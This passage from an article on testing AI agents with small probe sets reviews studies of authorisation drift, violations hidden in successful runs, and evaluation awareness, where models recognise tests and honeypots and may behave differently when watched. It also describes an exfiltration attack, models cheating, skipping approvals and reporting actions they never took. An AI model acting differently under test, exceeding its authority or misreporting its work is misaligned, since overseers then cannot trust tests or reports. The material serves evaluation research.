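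A model might say it has no preferences in a fresh conversation but say it prefers Python after a coding session. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched an assistant's usual manner, and the researchers compared it with the model's answer after meaningless text as long as the session. The main experiment used five of the probes and one session of 9,643 steps, and 17 of 23 models shifted by at least 0.30 points.

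The shift was usually present when Ding and colleagues first measured it, and it did not build up over the session. Across 169 occasions when the harness compacted the context, the average change was only −0.03. Extracts from unrelated sessions produced a similar shift, so engineers could probably reproduce it in a short probe by placing part of any real session before the question.

There are good reasons to treat this finding cautiously. When Ding and colleagues extended the experiment to all 57 sessions with one model, Claude Sonnet 5, the average shift was 0.165 points, and five judges disagreed on its direction. The probes also measure manner and stated preferences, which matter little to a finance department. Answers to plain factual questions hardly changed for nearly all the models. In a separate test, history from the same task made the next tool call more accurate, presumably because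 the history contained the right file names and error messages.

Still, the result is a problem for anyone who runs a fixed probe set only in fresh conversations, because the same probe can get a different answer during the agent's actual work. The engineers could put their 20 probes into copies of real sessions, which would take little more than running the probes as they are.

### Permission for one step, used for another

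A user who asks an agent to draft a follow-up email has given it permission to read the contact's record, but not a manager's mailbox, even though the mailbox may contain something useful. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, call this kind of overreach authorisation drift when nobody has tricked the agent into it.

The study used 648 tasks, each with a legitimate way to finish and several tempting ways to exceed the agent's authority. In each task, a permitted tool call returns a detail that makes an unauthorised call seem like the natural next step. The study tested 13 models and covers 25,207 trajectories, including comparisons between harnesses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the Qwen models, which completed over 90% of the tasks, exceeded their authority in 43% to 61% of runs. Llama 4 Maverick did so in only 3%, but it completed just 27% of the tasks, and an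 agent that does very little has few opportunities to exceed its authority.

The tasks rarely forced the models to overreach, since at least one model completed 86% of them without doing so. But the rates do not estimate how often agents overreach in ordinary work, because the researchers selected tasks that had produced overreach. They kept a task only if models overreached in at least two of eight trial runs, unless a person reviewed it after repeated failures. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was one of the two models used in those trials, which may partly explain why it later had the highest rate of all.

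Different kinds of overreach occurred at different points in a run. Agents tended to collect unnecessary data in the first half, and to go beyond the request or carry on after they should have stopped in the second half. They used forbidden tools latest, typically after 70% of the run. A probe that ends early would miss much of this. A probe could instead start from a prepared history of the earlier permitted calls and their results, and then check only the next few actions.

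Such a probe would need few repeats. When one of the three models with the highest rates overreached at least once in four attempts at a task, it overreached in 83% to 86% of those attempts on average. The difficulty is finding a situation that leads the agent to overreach.

### The right result by the wrong route

Suppose the invoice agent pays the right amount to the right supplier but skips a required approval. A checker that looks only at the payment records will pass the run. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this corrupt success. They tested three models on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline or shop customers. A judge read each successful run for violations, such as breaking company policy, inventing a price or claiming an action the agent had not taken.

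Between 27% and 78% of the successful attempts contained at least one violation. GPT-5 completed 58% of the retail tasks in all four attempts, but only 24% in all four without a violation. Counting violations also reversed the order of two models on retail tasks. Mistral-Large-3 had a higher success rate than Kimi-K2-Thinking (68% against 61%), but only 16% of its attempts were both successful and free of violations, against 27% of Kimi's.

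The judge was GPT-5, which was also one of the tested models. The researchers checked all 131 corrupt successes that it found in the airline tasks and confirmed about 94% of them. This suggests that few were false alarms, but the check did not measure how many violations the judge missed.

Corrupt success can occur in short tasks. These runs averaged seven to nine tool calls, so a dozen-step probe can contain one. To detect it, the probe needs a rule that checks the agent's steps as well as the result, and a longer run has more steps to check. Khanal and colleagues scored the outcome of each task, so their success rates probably include some corrupt successes too. Neither study measured whether the share of corrupt successes grows with task length.

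### Too many histories to test

An agent with ten tools can make 100,000 different sequences of five calls. A 12-step probe contains eight stretches of five consecutive calls, so the engineers' 20 probes cover at most 160 of these sequences, or 0.16%. A 200-step run has 10^200 possible sequences.

These numbers overstate the problem, because the agent will never make most of the sequences and many of the others lead to the same situation. A failure also usually depends on only a few events in the history. If it depends on two particular calls in a row, there are only 100 ordered pairs to test. Each probe contains 11 adjacent pairs, so 20 well-chosen probes could cover them all.

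The double payment also depends on only two events, the lost reply and the faulty summary, and a prepared history can place them close together. This works for each of the mechanisms above if the engineers know which events to combine. If they don't, they can combine events at random or take histories from recorded work, which at least doesn't require them to have thought of the failure first.

A prepared history must also be one that the agent could reach in real use. If an agent always checks the payment records immediately after a timeout, it will never reach step 170 with an unconfirmed payment, and a probe that starts there will produce a failure that cannot happen in real use. A history written by another model carries a similar risk. In their main experiment, Ding and colleagues put 23 models into a session that Claude had written, and no one has tested whether all of them would shift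 in the same way after their own work.

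## Whether behaviour on a probe carries over to other tasks

Suppose the invoice agent matches every invoice and works out every total, then stops without writing its closing report. The engineers could turn that run into a probe, but they would learn little about other runs from a copy of one. They need to know whether the agent tends to stop early whenever a task ends with a document to deliver, or whether something in this batch of invoices made it stop.

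Huang and colleagues built ProbeAgent, which automatically creates a test, explains why an agent failed it, and checks whether the same error appears in other tasks.

### How ProbeAgent follows up an error

ProbeAgent starts from benchmark tasks that the agent has already failed once. The study used 14 tasks from ten benchmarks, in areas such as code editing, spreadsheets, customer service and law. The model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites a task as a new probe, changing the setting or the demands of the work while keeping the question and the required outcome. This can fail, as when one draft turned a question about which scientist first predicted thinking machines into an unrelated code-editing task.

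ProbeAgent then runs each draft twice, once with the reference solution, which must pass, and once with an agent that does nothing, which must fail. If both runs go as required, a separate session of GPT-5.6 Sol reviews the instructions and the checker for shortcuts, missing requirements and leaked answers. Of 1,451 rounds of building, 349 failed when run, and the reviewer rejected 638 of the remaining 1,102. In 255 rounds the checker enforced a requirement that the instructions did not mention, and in 51 the environment revealed the solution.

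When the researchers examined 20 finished environments by hand, six still had a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format.

Handwritten probes need the same checks. The invoice engineers might write a double-payment probe whose checker only confirms that no invoice was paid twice. An agent that does nothing would pass, so the checker must also confirm that the agent paid the invoice.

When an agent fails a valid probe, GPT-5.6 Sol reads the trajectory and writes an explanation in four parts: the wrong or missing action, when it happened in the task, the condition that triggered it, and the action that would have corrected it. For the missing report, the explanation might be that the task required a file, but the agent did not save one after finishing its calculations and should have done so.

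ProbeAgent then builds sibling tasks around the proposed trigger. The same agent attempts each one three times, and a judge decides whether the error described in the explanation recurs. If the agent tries to save the file but fails, that is a different error. The error counts as recurring behaviour if it appears in at least one attempt on two thirds or more of the siblings, with a minimum of three siblings.

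Of Huang and colleagues' 239 explanations, 119 reached this stage before the search budget ran out, and 25 of those had fewer than three tested siblings. The table compares the results for the other 94 with what would happen if every error had a 10% chance of recurring in each attempt, with three independent attempts at each of three siblings.

| Result | Explanations | Share | Expected at 10% per attempt |
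|---|---|---|---|
| Recurred in no sibling | 48 | 51% | 39% |
| Recurred in fewer than two thirds | 26 | 28% | 43% |
| Recurred in two thirds or more | 20 | 21% | 18% |

### Why an error may not come back

Some of the 48 errors in the top row, though not necessarily all, were probably specific to one task. For example, the invoice agent might have stopped because one supplier's file was malformed, and no other task has that file.

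The explanation may also be wrong. A model writes it after reading only one trajectory, and it is easy to write a plausible explanation of a single failure. For example, the agent may have forgotten its report because the history had grown long, while the explanation attributes the failure to the requirement to deliver a file. Every sibling would then keep the file requirement, and short siblings would lack the long history that caused the failure.

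The error may instead be infrequent. An error with a 10% chance of occurring per attempt will be absent from all nine attempts 39% of the time, and one with a 1% chance will be absent 91% of the time. Most fringe failures would therefore look specific to one task under this procedure, even if the explanation were right. The results are more polarised than the 10% column, so errors probably differ in how likely they are to recur, but chance could account for many of the 48.

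Engineers can rule out some of these possibilities by rerunning the original task. If the error recurs in nearly every rerun but never in the sibling tasks, chance is a poor explanation for the difference. If it recurs in only a tenth of the reruns, they need about 29 attempts at a sibling task with the same error rate to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They can also remove the suspected trigger from the original task. If the error persists, that trigger is a wrong or incomplete explanation.

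An error that recurs across sibling tasks also may not depend on the trigger they share. An agent that stops early in half of all tasks will stop early in the siblings, whatever their trigger. ProbeAgent does not compare the siblings with similar tasks that lack the trigger, so it cannot show that the trigger matters. An error can also count as "recurring behaviour" even if the agent usually avoids it. With three siblings, an error with a 30% chance per attempt has a 73% chance of meeting the criterion.

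Changing the surroundings can also expose a failure that the original probe missed. Saban gave agents a developer's workflow whose final phase sends data to an outside party. In one version, which Saban calls a cognitive-load attack, GPT-5.4 sent nothing in 90 runs. In another, which split the work so that a harmless step came before the harmful one, the same model sent the data in 92% of 90 runs. (A judge that read the trajectories reported that 73% of the 90 clean runs were successful attacks, because the agent had described the malicious script without running it.)

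### How many kinds of failure there are

If one cause can produce failures in many tasks, engineers would like to count causes rather than failures. ProbeAgent collected 1,244 failures from 22 configurations, each a pairing of a model with a harness. It converts the explanation of each failure into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, links explanations that are close together into groups, and uses GPT-5.6 Sol to decide whether to link some of the borderline pairs. It then splits any group unless the average distance between its members is smaller, by a set margin, than the shortest distance from any member to an outsider.

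The model wrote descriptions for 536 of the resulting 565 groups that fitted every member and excluded the most similar failures outside the group. Two people checked descriptions against 30 failures. On average, they accepted 90% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83% of similar descriptions from other groups. This suggests that the descriptions are mostly accurate, but that similar groups are not always easy to tell apart.

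Failures in the same broad category can have different causes. In a set of 961 failures, 264 were categorised as "incomplete", and ProbeAgent's grouping by cause spread these over 163 groups. Some agents planned a call and never made it. Others kept researching until the run ended, or handed a customer to a human and skipped the closing steps. A single probe for whether an agent finishes the job would test only a small part of this category.

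But the number of groups depends heavily on the rule. When Huang and colleagues removed the requirement that each group be internally similar, the same 961 failures formed 23 groups instead of 505, because chains of similar failures linked ones that had little in common. One of the 23 groups held 650 failures. A much stricter margin gave 665 groups. Twenty probes, each for a different mode, would cover 87% of the modes under the loosest rule and 4% under the rule that gave 505.

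The researchers also set some failures aside and assigned them to groups afterwards. A model-based check agreed with 91.8% of the assignments to the finer groups and 78.0% of the assignments to the 23 large groups. The evidence for the finer grouping is weaker than these figures suggest, because the check compares each new failure with just one member of the group, and one member represents a small, narrow group better than a large one. For the invoice engineers, it makes more sense to treat two failures as one mode if the same repair would prevent both. Any claim about the share of modes that a probe set covers should state the grouping rule it used.

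Of the groups, 361 contained only one failure, which suggests that further testing would find more kinds of failure. Statisticians can use such counts to estimate how many. Only 27 groups contained failures from more than one configuration. Four of the nine pairs of configurations that differed only in model version or only in harness shared at least one group, compared with 26 of the other 181 pairs.

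This suggests that a regression suite built from an old agent's mistakes may miss the next version's, since they may be different. It doesn't measure how different they will be, because ProbeAgent invents new tasks as it goes. Each configuration therefore faced different tests, and two agents with the same weakness may never have encountered the same trigger.

### Small sets can predict scores

There is much better evidence that small test sets predict how agents compare overall. In FailureScope, Saban grouped questions that largely the same models got wrong, so a science question could share a cluster with an arithmetic problem. The data came from 18 models and 2,664 single-turn questions, of which Saban kept the 1,253 that at least one of four frontier models had failed.

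Saban tested the clusters by leaving out one model at a time, building clusters from the other 17, and using a small sample of questions to estimate where the missing model was weakest. Kendall's τ measures how well the estimated ranking of clusters matches the actual one. If there are no ties, (τ + 1)/2 is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order. With 50 questions spread across the clusters, τ was 0.81, so about nine in ten pairs were in the right order. With 50 random questions, τ was 0.34, or about two in three pairs. The exact figure of 0.81 deserves little weight, since τ fell to 0.74 with 100 questions, but the advantage over random choice at 50 questions is large.

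The 0.81 measures how well the sample ranks one model's own weaknesses. The clusters did not help to rank the models against each other. With 25 questions, the cluster method had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the models' true order, the lowest of six methods. Random questions reached 0.72 and the best method 0.77.

Saban could also predict a new model's weak clusters without testing the model, by copying the results of the most similar model. Given one cluster that the new model mostly failed and one that it mostly passed, this method rated the failed cluster as riskier about 88% of the time. A cluster counted as weak only if the model failed more than half its questions, so a failure that occurs once in 1,000 attempts would not show up as a weakness.

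*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tests ways to shorten eight agent benchmarks. It proposes keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed, which removes 44% to 70% of the tasks. Across several tests on new agents, the rankings from the best selection methods had average correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 with those from the full benchmark. These methods predicted the scores themselves less consistently, explaining 90% of the variance between agents in the easiest test but only 54% when Ndzomga repeatedly held out a random fifth of the agents.

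In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), scores on a fixed set of 40 tasks were close to the full score, differing by 2.3 points on average and 9.8 at most. The choice of tasks hardly mattered for ranking, because any balanced set of that size kept most of the order.

These sets work best when agents differ a lot. When Huang and colleagues ran several configurations on the same 18 trials, failure rates ranged from 22% for Kimi K3 to 94% for GPT-5.4-nano, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. But Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 differed on seven trials, six of them in the same model's favour, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 13% of the time.

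A ranking of models may also change when the harness changes. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 benchmarks and gave each ranking a reliability score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the order would not change under new test conditions. Rankings of complete systems, including the harness, scored between 0.935 and 0.994, while rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.148 and 0.841. Even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the model scores by at most 0.097, because extra tasks cannot show how a model would perform in an untested harness.

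Choosing tasks because they help rank systems can make a test set worse at catching rare failures. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, at least 95% of the systems passed each of 28 tasks, 26 of which concerned resisting unsafe pressure or reporting misconduct. These 28 tasks barely affect the ranking, so the researchers consider them candidates for replacement. Ndzomga's rule would drop them too. Dropping them is sensible for a leaderboard, but a regression suite should keep a test that nearly every agent passes, because a new version that fails it has probably got worse in a way that matters.

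### Whether good behaviours go together

An overall score would be more informative about untested failures if models that behaved well in one respect also tended to behave well in others. Petrova and Burden (2026) tested this in *Pressure Reveals Character* with 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including honesty, protecting privacy and accepting shutdown. In one scenario, a user wants help polishing the pitch for a business that loses $90 on every customer, and claims impressive startup credentials when the model objects. The model should keep objecting. A judge scored 24 models from 1 to 5 on each scenario.

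Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on others. The average correlation between two behaviours was 0.54, and 95% of the correlations were positive. A single weighted average of the scores on all 37 behaviours accounted for 60% of the variation between models. Petrova and Burden suggest that a model's general score might predict how well it does on untested behaviours.

Petrova and Burden did not try this, and there are reasons to expect less from it than the 60% suggests. With a correlation of 0.54, one behaviour explains about 29% of the variance in another. The models ranged from weak to excellent, with averages from 2.92 to 4.66, and a pattern across such a wide range may be little help in comparing two similar candidates. Part of the pattern may also reflect general ability, since the general score correlated at 0.72 with an index of capabilities among the 19 models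 with data. Another possible explanation, which Petrova and Burden acknowledge, is that developers are training for many of these behaviours at once.

The general score was also less informative about behaviours that models almost always got right. Models averaged 4.83 on not deliberately underperforming in tests, and this behaviour's correlation with the general score was only 0.23. When nearly every model does well, there is little variation to predict. The same problem applies to rare failures, because most agents will show none. With about 24 scenarios per behaviour, a failure that occurs in one conversation in 1,000 would usually not affect the scores.

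Self-preservation was the only behaviour that correlated negatively with the general score, but with 24 models the correlation of −0.11 is indistinguishable from zero. It therefore gives little support to the possible tension Petrova and Burden see between pursuing goals persistently and accepting shutdown. It is safer to conclude that the general score gave no useful information about self-preservation.

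A high average can also hide a specific weakness. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the best overall score, 4.66, but scored 3.36 on prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer for it. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 3.66 and scored 1.56 on actively safeguarding sensitive data.

Results from conversations may not carry over to agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that did well on ordinary safety evaluations and then misbehaved when researchers gave them autonomy and conflicting goals. These results show that a model can do well on ordinary tests and still fail seriously elsewhere, but they don't show how often this happens in real use, because the researchers designed the situations to put the models under pressure.

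### Why an average is easier to predict than one failure

Fifty tasks can rank agents well even though an agent's success on one task is a poor guide to its success on another. Ndzomga found that the average correlation between two tasks in the same benchmark was only 0.03 to 0.30, and on GAIA it was 0.15.

Averaging explains this. Each result reflects a little of the agent's general ability and a lot that is specific to the task, and the specific parts tend to cancel out over many tasks. If every pair of tasks has correlation r, the scores on two separate sets of k tasks have the correlation

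kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to work out how long a test should be. With r = 0.15 and 50 tasks in each set, the correlation is 0.90, so two sets with no tasks in common rank agents in nearly the same order.

Nothing cancels out when the target is a single task. Under the same assumption, the correlation between the average of k tasks and the result on one further task is

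r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r).

For 50 tasks, this correlation is 0.37. It approaches √r, or 0.39, as the number of tasks grows, so scores on even an unlimited number of GAIA questions would explain only 15% of the variance in the score on one more. Some of the remaining variance is chance variation between runs, which no probe set could predict.

The same arithmetic applies to the invoice engineers. Their 20 probes may be enough to show that one agent is generally better than another at reconciling invoices. But paying an invoice twice after a faulty summary is a failure in one specific situation, and adding probes of unrelated situations will hardly help the engineers predict whether either agent will do it. A probe that shares a cause with the failure can predict it much better than the formula suggests, but the engineers need evidence of that shared cause, which an average score does not provide.

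### Two agents with the same score

Suppose the firm is choosing between two agents. Each passes all 20 probes and completes 95% of real runs correctly. When either fails, it usually stops and asks a person for help, which takes a few minutes.

The first agent pays an invoice twice in one run in 1,000, because the summary sometimes omits a payment attempt. The second agent looks up every invoice in the payment records before paying it, so it never pays twice. But it reads the suppliers' bank details only at the start of a run. In one run in 1,000, a supplier changes its account after the run starts, and the agent sends the money to the old account. The agent's probe for changed bank details misses this failure because the change in the probe happened overnight, before the run began.

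The agents tie on these scores. Each makes about 100 bad payments over 100,000 runs, but they need different repairs. An idempotency key computed from the invoice would stop the double payments but not the payments to old bank accounts.

The average success rate would be a poor way to find either problem. If the engineers fixed the double payments, the first agent's success rate would rise only from 95% to 95.1%. They would need about 750,000 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If they counted double payments directly, 3,000 runs would give them a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

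An agent with a higher score can even have worse rare failures. An agent that stops to ask for help whenever a record looks odd will complete fewer runs but may also make fewer bad payments. In Cao and colleagues' study of authorisation drift, ranking models by completed tasks would have put Llama 4 Maverick below models that exceeded their authority far more often.

The engineers' best chance of learning about a failure they haven't foreseen is to test a habit that would prevent it. An agent that checks the records before every payment will not pay twice, whether it lost track because of a summary, a restart or a colleague who paid the invoice by hand. The engineers could test this habit with siblings in which someone has already issued a refund, placed an order or sent a contract, but nothing in the agent's context shows it. If the agent checks first in 20 varied cases, it probably has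 the habit, which is some evidence that it would also avoid double payments from causes the engineers never thought of. They would still have no evidence about whether it would pay into the old bank account, since an agent can check every payment record and never reread the supplier's details.

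## When the model can tell a probe from real work

Passing 20 varied tests of a habit is evidence about real work only if the agent keeps the habit when it isn't being tested. The invoice engineers' probes may be easy to spot. The suppliers have names like Acme Ltd, the amounts are round, and the payment records hold a dozen tidy entries, whereas the firm's real records contain misspelt names and years of disputes. If the agent suspects it is being tested, it might check the payment records every time, but skip the check in real work.

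### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. A model that suspects a test may or may not say so in its reasoning, and may or may not act differently. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures recognition by asking models to distinguish tests from real use. It separately counts how often models mention, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Neither figure measures whether a model's behaviour changed.

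Only a change in behaviour breaks the inference from a probe to real work. Suppose that in a given situation an agent fails with probability v when it suspects a test and u when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in a share a of probes and a share b of equivalent real runs, then

real failure rate − probe failure rate = (a − b)(u − v).

If the agent behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, u equals v and the gap is zero, however easily it recognises tests. The gap is also zero if the agent is as suspicious in real work as it is in probes. But suppose it recognises every probe, never suspects a test in real work, and fails one time in 1,000 with suspicion (v) and one time in ten without (u). The failure rate is then 0.1% in the probes and 10% in real work. More probes of the same kind would not help, because even 30,000 runs without a failure would put a limit only on v.

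An agent can behave differently in a probe without having any belief about tests. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) separates two reasons why behaviour may depend on signs of a test. A model may have overfitted to regular features of tests, or it may use those features to pursue different objectives in different contexts. Both look the same inside the test, so engineers cannot tell them apart from probe results alone.

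### What GPT-5.2 recognised and what it mentioned

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, applied three measures to trajectories from GPT-5.2. First, a separate copy of the model read each trajectory and classified it as real use or a test. Second, a monitor searched the model's reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test, meaning a test of how it chooses to behave. Third, another monitor looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about the oversight process.

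The tests included scheming tests, which check for covert deception or sabotage, and reward-hacking tests, which check whether the model passes without doing the intended work. The other four sets measured capability.

| Source of trajectories | Classified as a test | Stated awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
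| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (public, coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (private, coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
| AIME (public, mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private, questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

The detector labelled 98.9% to 100% of the trajectories in each group of tests as tests. It also mislabelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests, and many of these involved users who were informally testing the model or wanted help with school assignments.

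Stated awareness of being tested varied much more between sets. The 26.80% figure comes mostly from one set about sabotaging a safety evaluation, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 scheming trajectories and had a rate of 43.68%. In eight of the other 14 scheming sets, the monitor found no such statements. Yet the detector recognised at least 99.66% of the trajectories in every set. A model's failure to mention a test is therefore poor evidence that it can't recognise one.

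The detection figures may overstate what GPT-5.2 detected while working. The detector read a finished trajectory and answered a direct question about it, whereas an agent must detect the signs unprompted and partway through the task. The real conversations also came from ChatGPT and excluded traffic from OpenAI's coding agent, so the detector could sometimes have told them apart from probes by the kind of work alone.

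The monitors also rated how much metagaming influenced the model's decisions, from 0 to 100. The average was 50.5 in scheming tests, 72.7 in reward-hacking tests and 0.08 in real conversations. These ratings come closest to measuring a change in behaviour, but they depend on how a monitor interpreted the model's reasoning. The researchers did not compare the same situations with and without awareness.

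### Why a fixed set is especially exposed

According to its reasoning, the detector relied largely on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. A fixed set of probes repeats such features in every run and for every new version of the agent. Keeping the set private does not solve this, since the detector recognised OpenAI's private sets almost as reliably as the public ones.

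Leakage makes recognition easier still. Once people publish a test, its text and discussions of it can enter the training data of later models. Tests for scheming appear to have lost value in this way. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, evaluated Meta's model Muse Spark and found the highest rate of stated awareness it had seen. According to the online essay *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the model's reasoning named Apollo and METR, another testing organisation, and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots". (A honeypot is a planted opportunity to misbehave.)

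The most likely explanation is that Muse Spark had learned about such tests in training. This does not prove that these particular scenarios had leaked, since a model that knows this kind of test may recognise new scenarios too. METR raised the same problem when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. According to the essay, METR considered artificial honeypots less informative when models can recognise them, and gave "Uncertain" as its level of agreement with the claim that the model cannot hide misaligned goals.

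Tuning can make a probe set less informative even if the set has never been shared. Suppose the invoice agent fails the timeout probe, so the engineers add an instruction to look up the payment after that error message. The agent now passes, but the fix may work only for that message. To find out, the engineers could write new versions of all 20 probes after they finish tuning. If the agent passes all 20 old probes and only 14 of the new ones, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 2% of the time. This comparison can reveal the effects of leakage and tuning, but not a general ability to recognise tests, because the new probes share the old ones' style.

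A fixed set of probes may also become easier for newer models to recognise. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) put awareness of being tested at 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. Some models searched for files such as grader.py during tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 states its awareness significantly more often than earlier models did. These results only capture awareness that models state, so part of the rise could come from models stating it more often rather than recognising more tests.

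### Making a test look like real work

One remedy is to make tests more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, tried this with Petri, a tool in which an auditor model invents a situation, plays the user and simulates the tools. In each of five scenarios, the tested model had to fix a bug without editing the tests, but no correct code could pass one of them. Editing that test counted as reward hacking.

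Kissane and colleagues measured realism by having a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read one audit trajectory and one real trajectory and rank them by how likely each was to come from a real user. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge ranked the audit as more realistic. A judge that could not tell audits from real work would produce a rate of 50%. They compared trajectories in pairs because the judge sometimes confidently labelled real work as a test when it rated one trajectory at a time.

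The win rate was 4.6% when the auditor made up everything itself, and rose to 32.8% when the researchers gave it real system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), tool definitions and codebases. The judge also became much less likely to call an audit "too clean".

The tested model, also Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not reward hack at a significantly different rate in the more realistic audits. This is some evidence that its behaviour on these tasks does not depend heavily on how artificial they look. But with 50 audits per condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate change. If the model had hacked in half of the default audits, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 27 percentage points.

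The more realistic audits were still recognisable in about two thirds of pairs. Kissane and colleagues note that a model might change its behaviour only when it is nearly certain which situation it is in, and this experiment did not make the model that certain. Other models may respond differently. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 hacked slightly more often in the realistic audits, although the uncertainty was large.

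A low win rate does not prove that a model notices the test while it works. One of the researchers behind *testing gemini models for scheming tendencies* points out that telling a model that one of two trajectories is a test makes the test much easier to recognise.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added two measures to make the tool's tests more realistic. A classifier checks each of the auditor's actions before the tested model sees it, and sends implausible ones back for rewriting. Anthropic also revised the auditor's written briefs, adding specific names and places, removing language that implied nobody was watching, and moving opportunities to misbehave to later and less prominent positions.

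In Claude models, the two measures together reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3%, compared with 37.2% for the classifier alone and 21.7% for the new briefs alone. Anthropic had revised its methods based on what models stated in their reasoning, and it has no concrete evidence of how much unstated awareness fell.

Rates of misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar for most models, but several took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. Anthropic read the trajectories and found that this was probably because some models had missed or ignored the opportunities, which were now surrounded by mundane material. More realism can therefore make a probe less sensitive. If the engineers hide an already paid invoice among 300 others and the agent never opens it, a pass is no evidence of whether the agent would pay it again. The checker should therefore record whether the agent opened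 the invoice.

Some situations look like tests even when the surrounding details are realistic. Kissane and colleagues also used a scenario in which the model learns that it will be shut down and can prevent it. With real system prompts, tools and codebases, the win rate stayed near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real materials as well raised it only to 19.3%. Real conversations with harmful requests also looked less realistic to the judge than ordinary coding sessions.

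Whether this matters depends on b, the share of equivalent real runs in which the model suspects a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 likewise says that suspicion in a test reflects how a model will behave in real high-stakes work if the model is just as suspicious there, but that the test may mislead otherwise. Anthropic cannot yet tell which is true, because it lacks a reliable source of comparable real trajectories.

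### Awareness can improve behaviour or worsen it

People who test models often assume that tests can only understate how often a model misbehaves, because it behaves better when it suspects a test. Some evidence supports this. Hobbhahn reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding awareness reduced it.

Anthropic's evidence comes from suppressing a direction in Mythos 5's internal activations. The researchers derived the direction from prompts about agents that behave differently when someone is watching, then suppressed it in 200 audit scenarios chosen to over-represent those in which models mention tests. Stated awareness of being tested fell and misaligned behaviour rose. The largest increases were in accepting authorisation that the model could not verify and in bypassing approval steps.

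Several results weaken the case for a causal effect. Suppressing a second direction, related to monitoring, increased misaligned behaviour without significantly reducing stated awareness. A third direction, meant to separate a test from a conversation, had no more effect than control directions unrelated to tests, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving. The controls' effects on misaligned behaviour were comparable to the first direction's or smaller. Anthropic's measures of awareness also correlated only weakly with one another, so it is unclear what the intervention removed.

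Gemini sometimes behaves worse when it recognises that a situation is artificial. Google DeepMind's *models may behave worse when eval aware* describes a task in which Gemini has 15 guesses to find a number between 1 and 1,024, and the feedback is wrong 30% of the time. Gemini can cheat by opening the file that holds the answer, although the instructions forbid cheating. Across this and two other sets of tests, Gemini behaved unethically less often than usual when its reasoning described a trap or a safety test, and more often when its reasoning described a puzzle or a simulation.

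This is a correlation, and Google DeepMind does not claim to have shown a cause. A task that makes cheating tempting may also look more like a puzzle. But other results also fit an explanation based on role-play. *Gram* (2026) tested Gemini models in 17 simulated scenarios with incentives for sabotage and found misbehaviour in about 2–3% of trajectories. It attributes many of these cases to overeagerness, including excessive role-playing. If Gemini would not treat real work as a game, such tests overstate how often it would misbehave there.

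*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared models from three developers. For each of the auditor's actions, the method generates several candidates, improves them with feedback from a copy of the tested model, and keeps the one that looks most like real use. Judges then scored the trajectories for concerning behaviour.

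| Tested model | Win rate before | Win rate after | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

The more realistic audits were also longer and more gradual, and their harmful requests were less overt. The table therefore does not prove that GPT-5.5 behaves worse when it suspects a test, or that the other three models behave better. In the default audits, much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour consisted of drastic acts such as emailing a regulator. The trigger was documented wrongdoing combined with a blunt order to stand down and no human within reach, and the realistic audits never produced that combination.

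The changes in the tests could also explain the results for the Claude models. Sonnet 4.6 went along with harm hidden in routine work, but the default auditor tended to state the harm openly, which led the model to refuse. The increase for Opus 4.8 came partly from skipping approvals and reporting actions it had not performed, and the longer workflows gave it more chances to do both. A model may fail more often in a realistic audit because it no longer suspects a test, or because the problem is harder to spot.

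Engineers therefore cannot correct a test result that shows no failures by a standard amount, or assume that the model fails at least as often in real work as in the test.

### Changing the cues and nothing else

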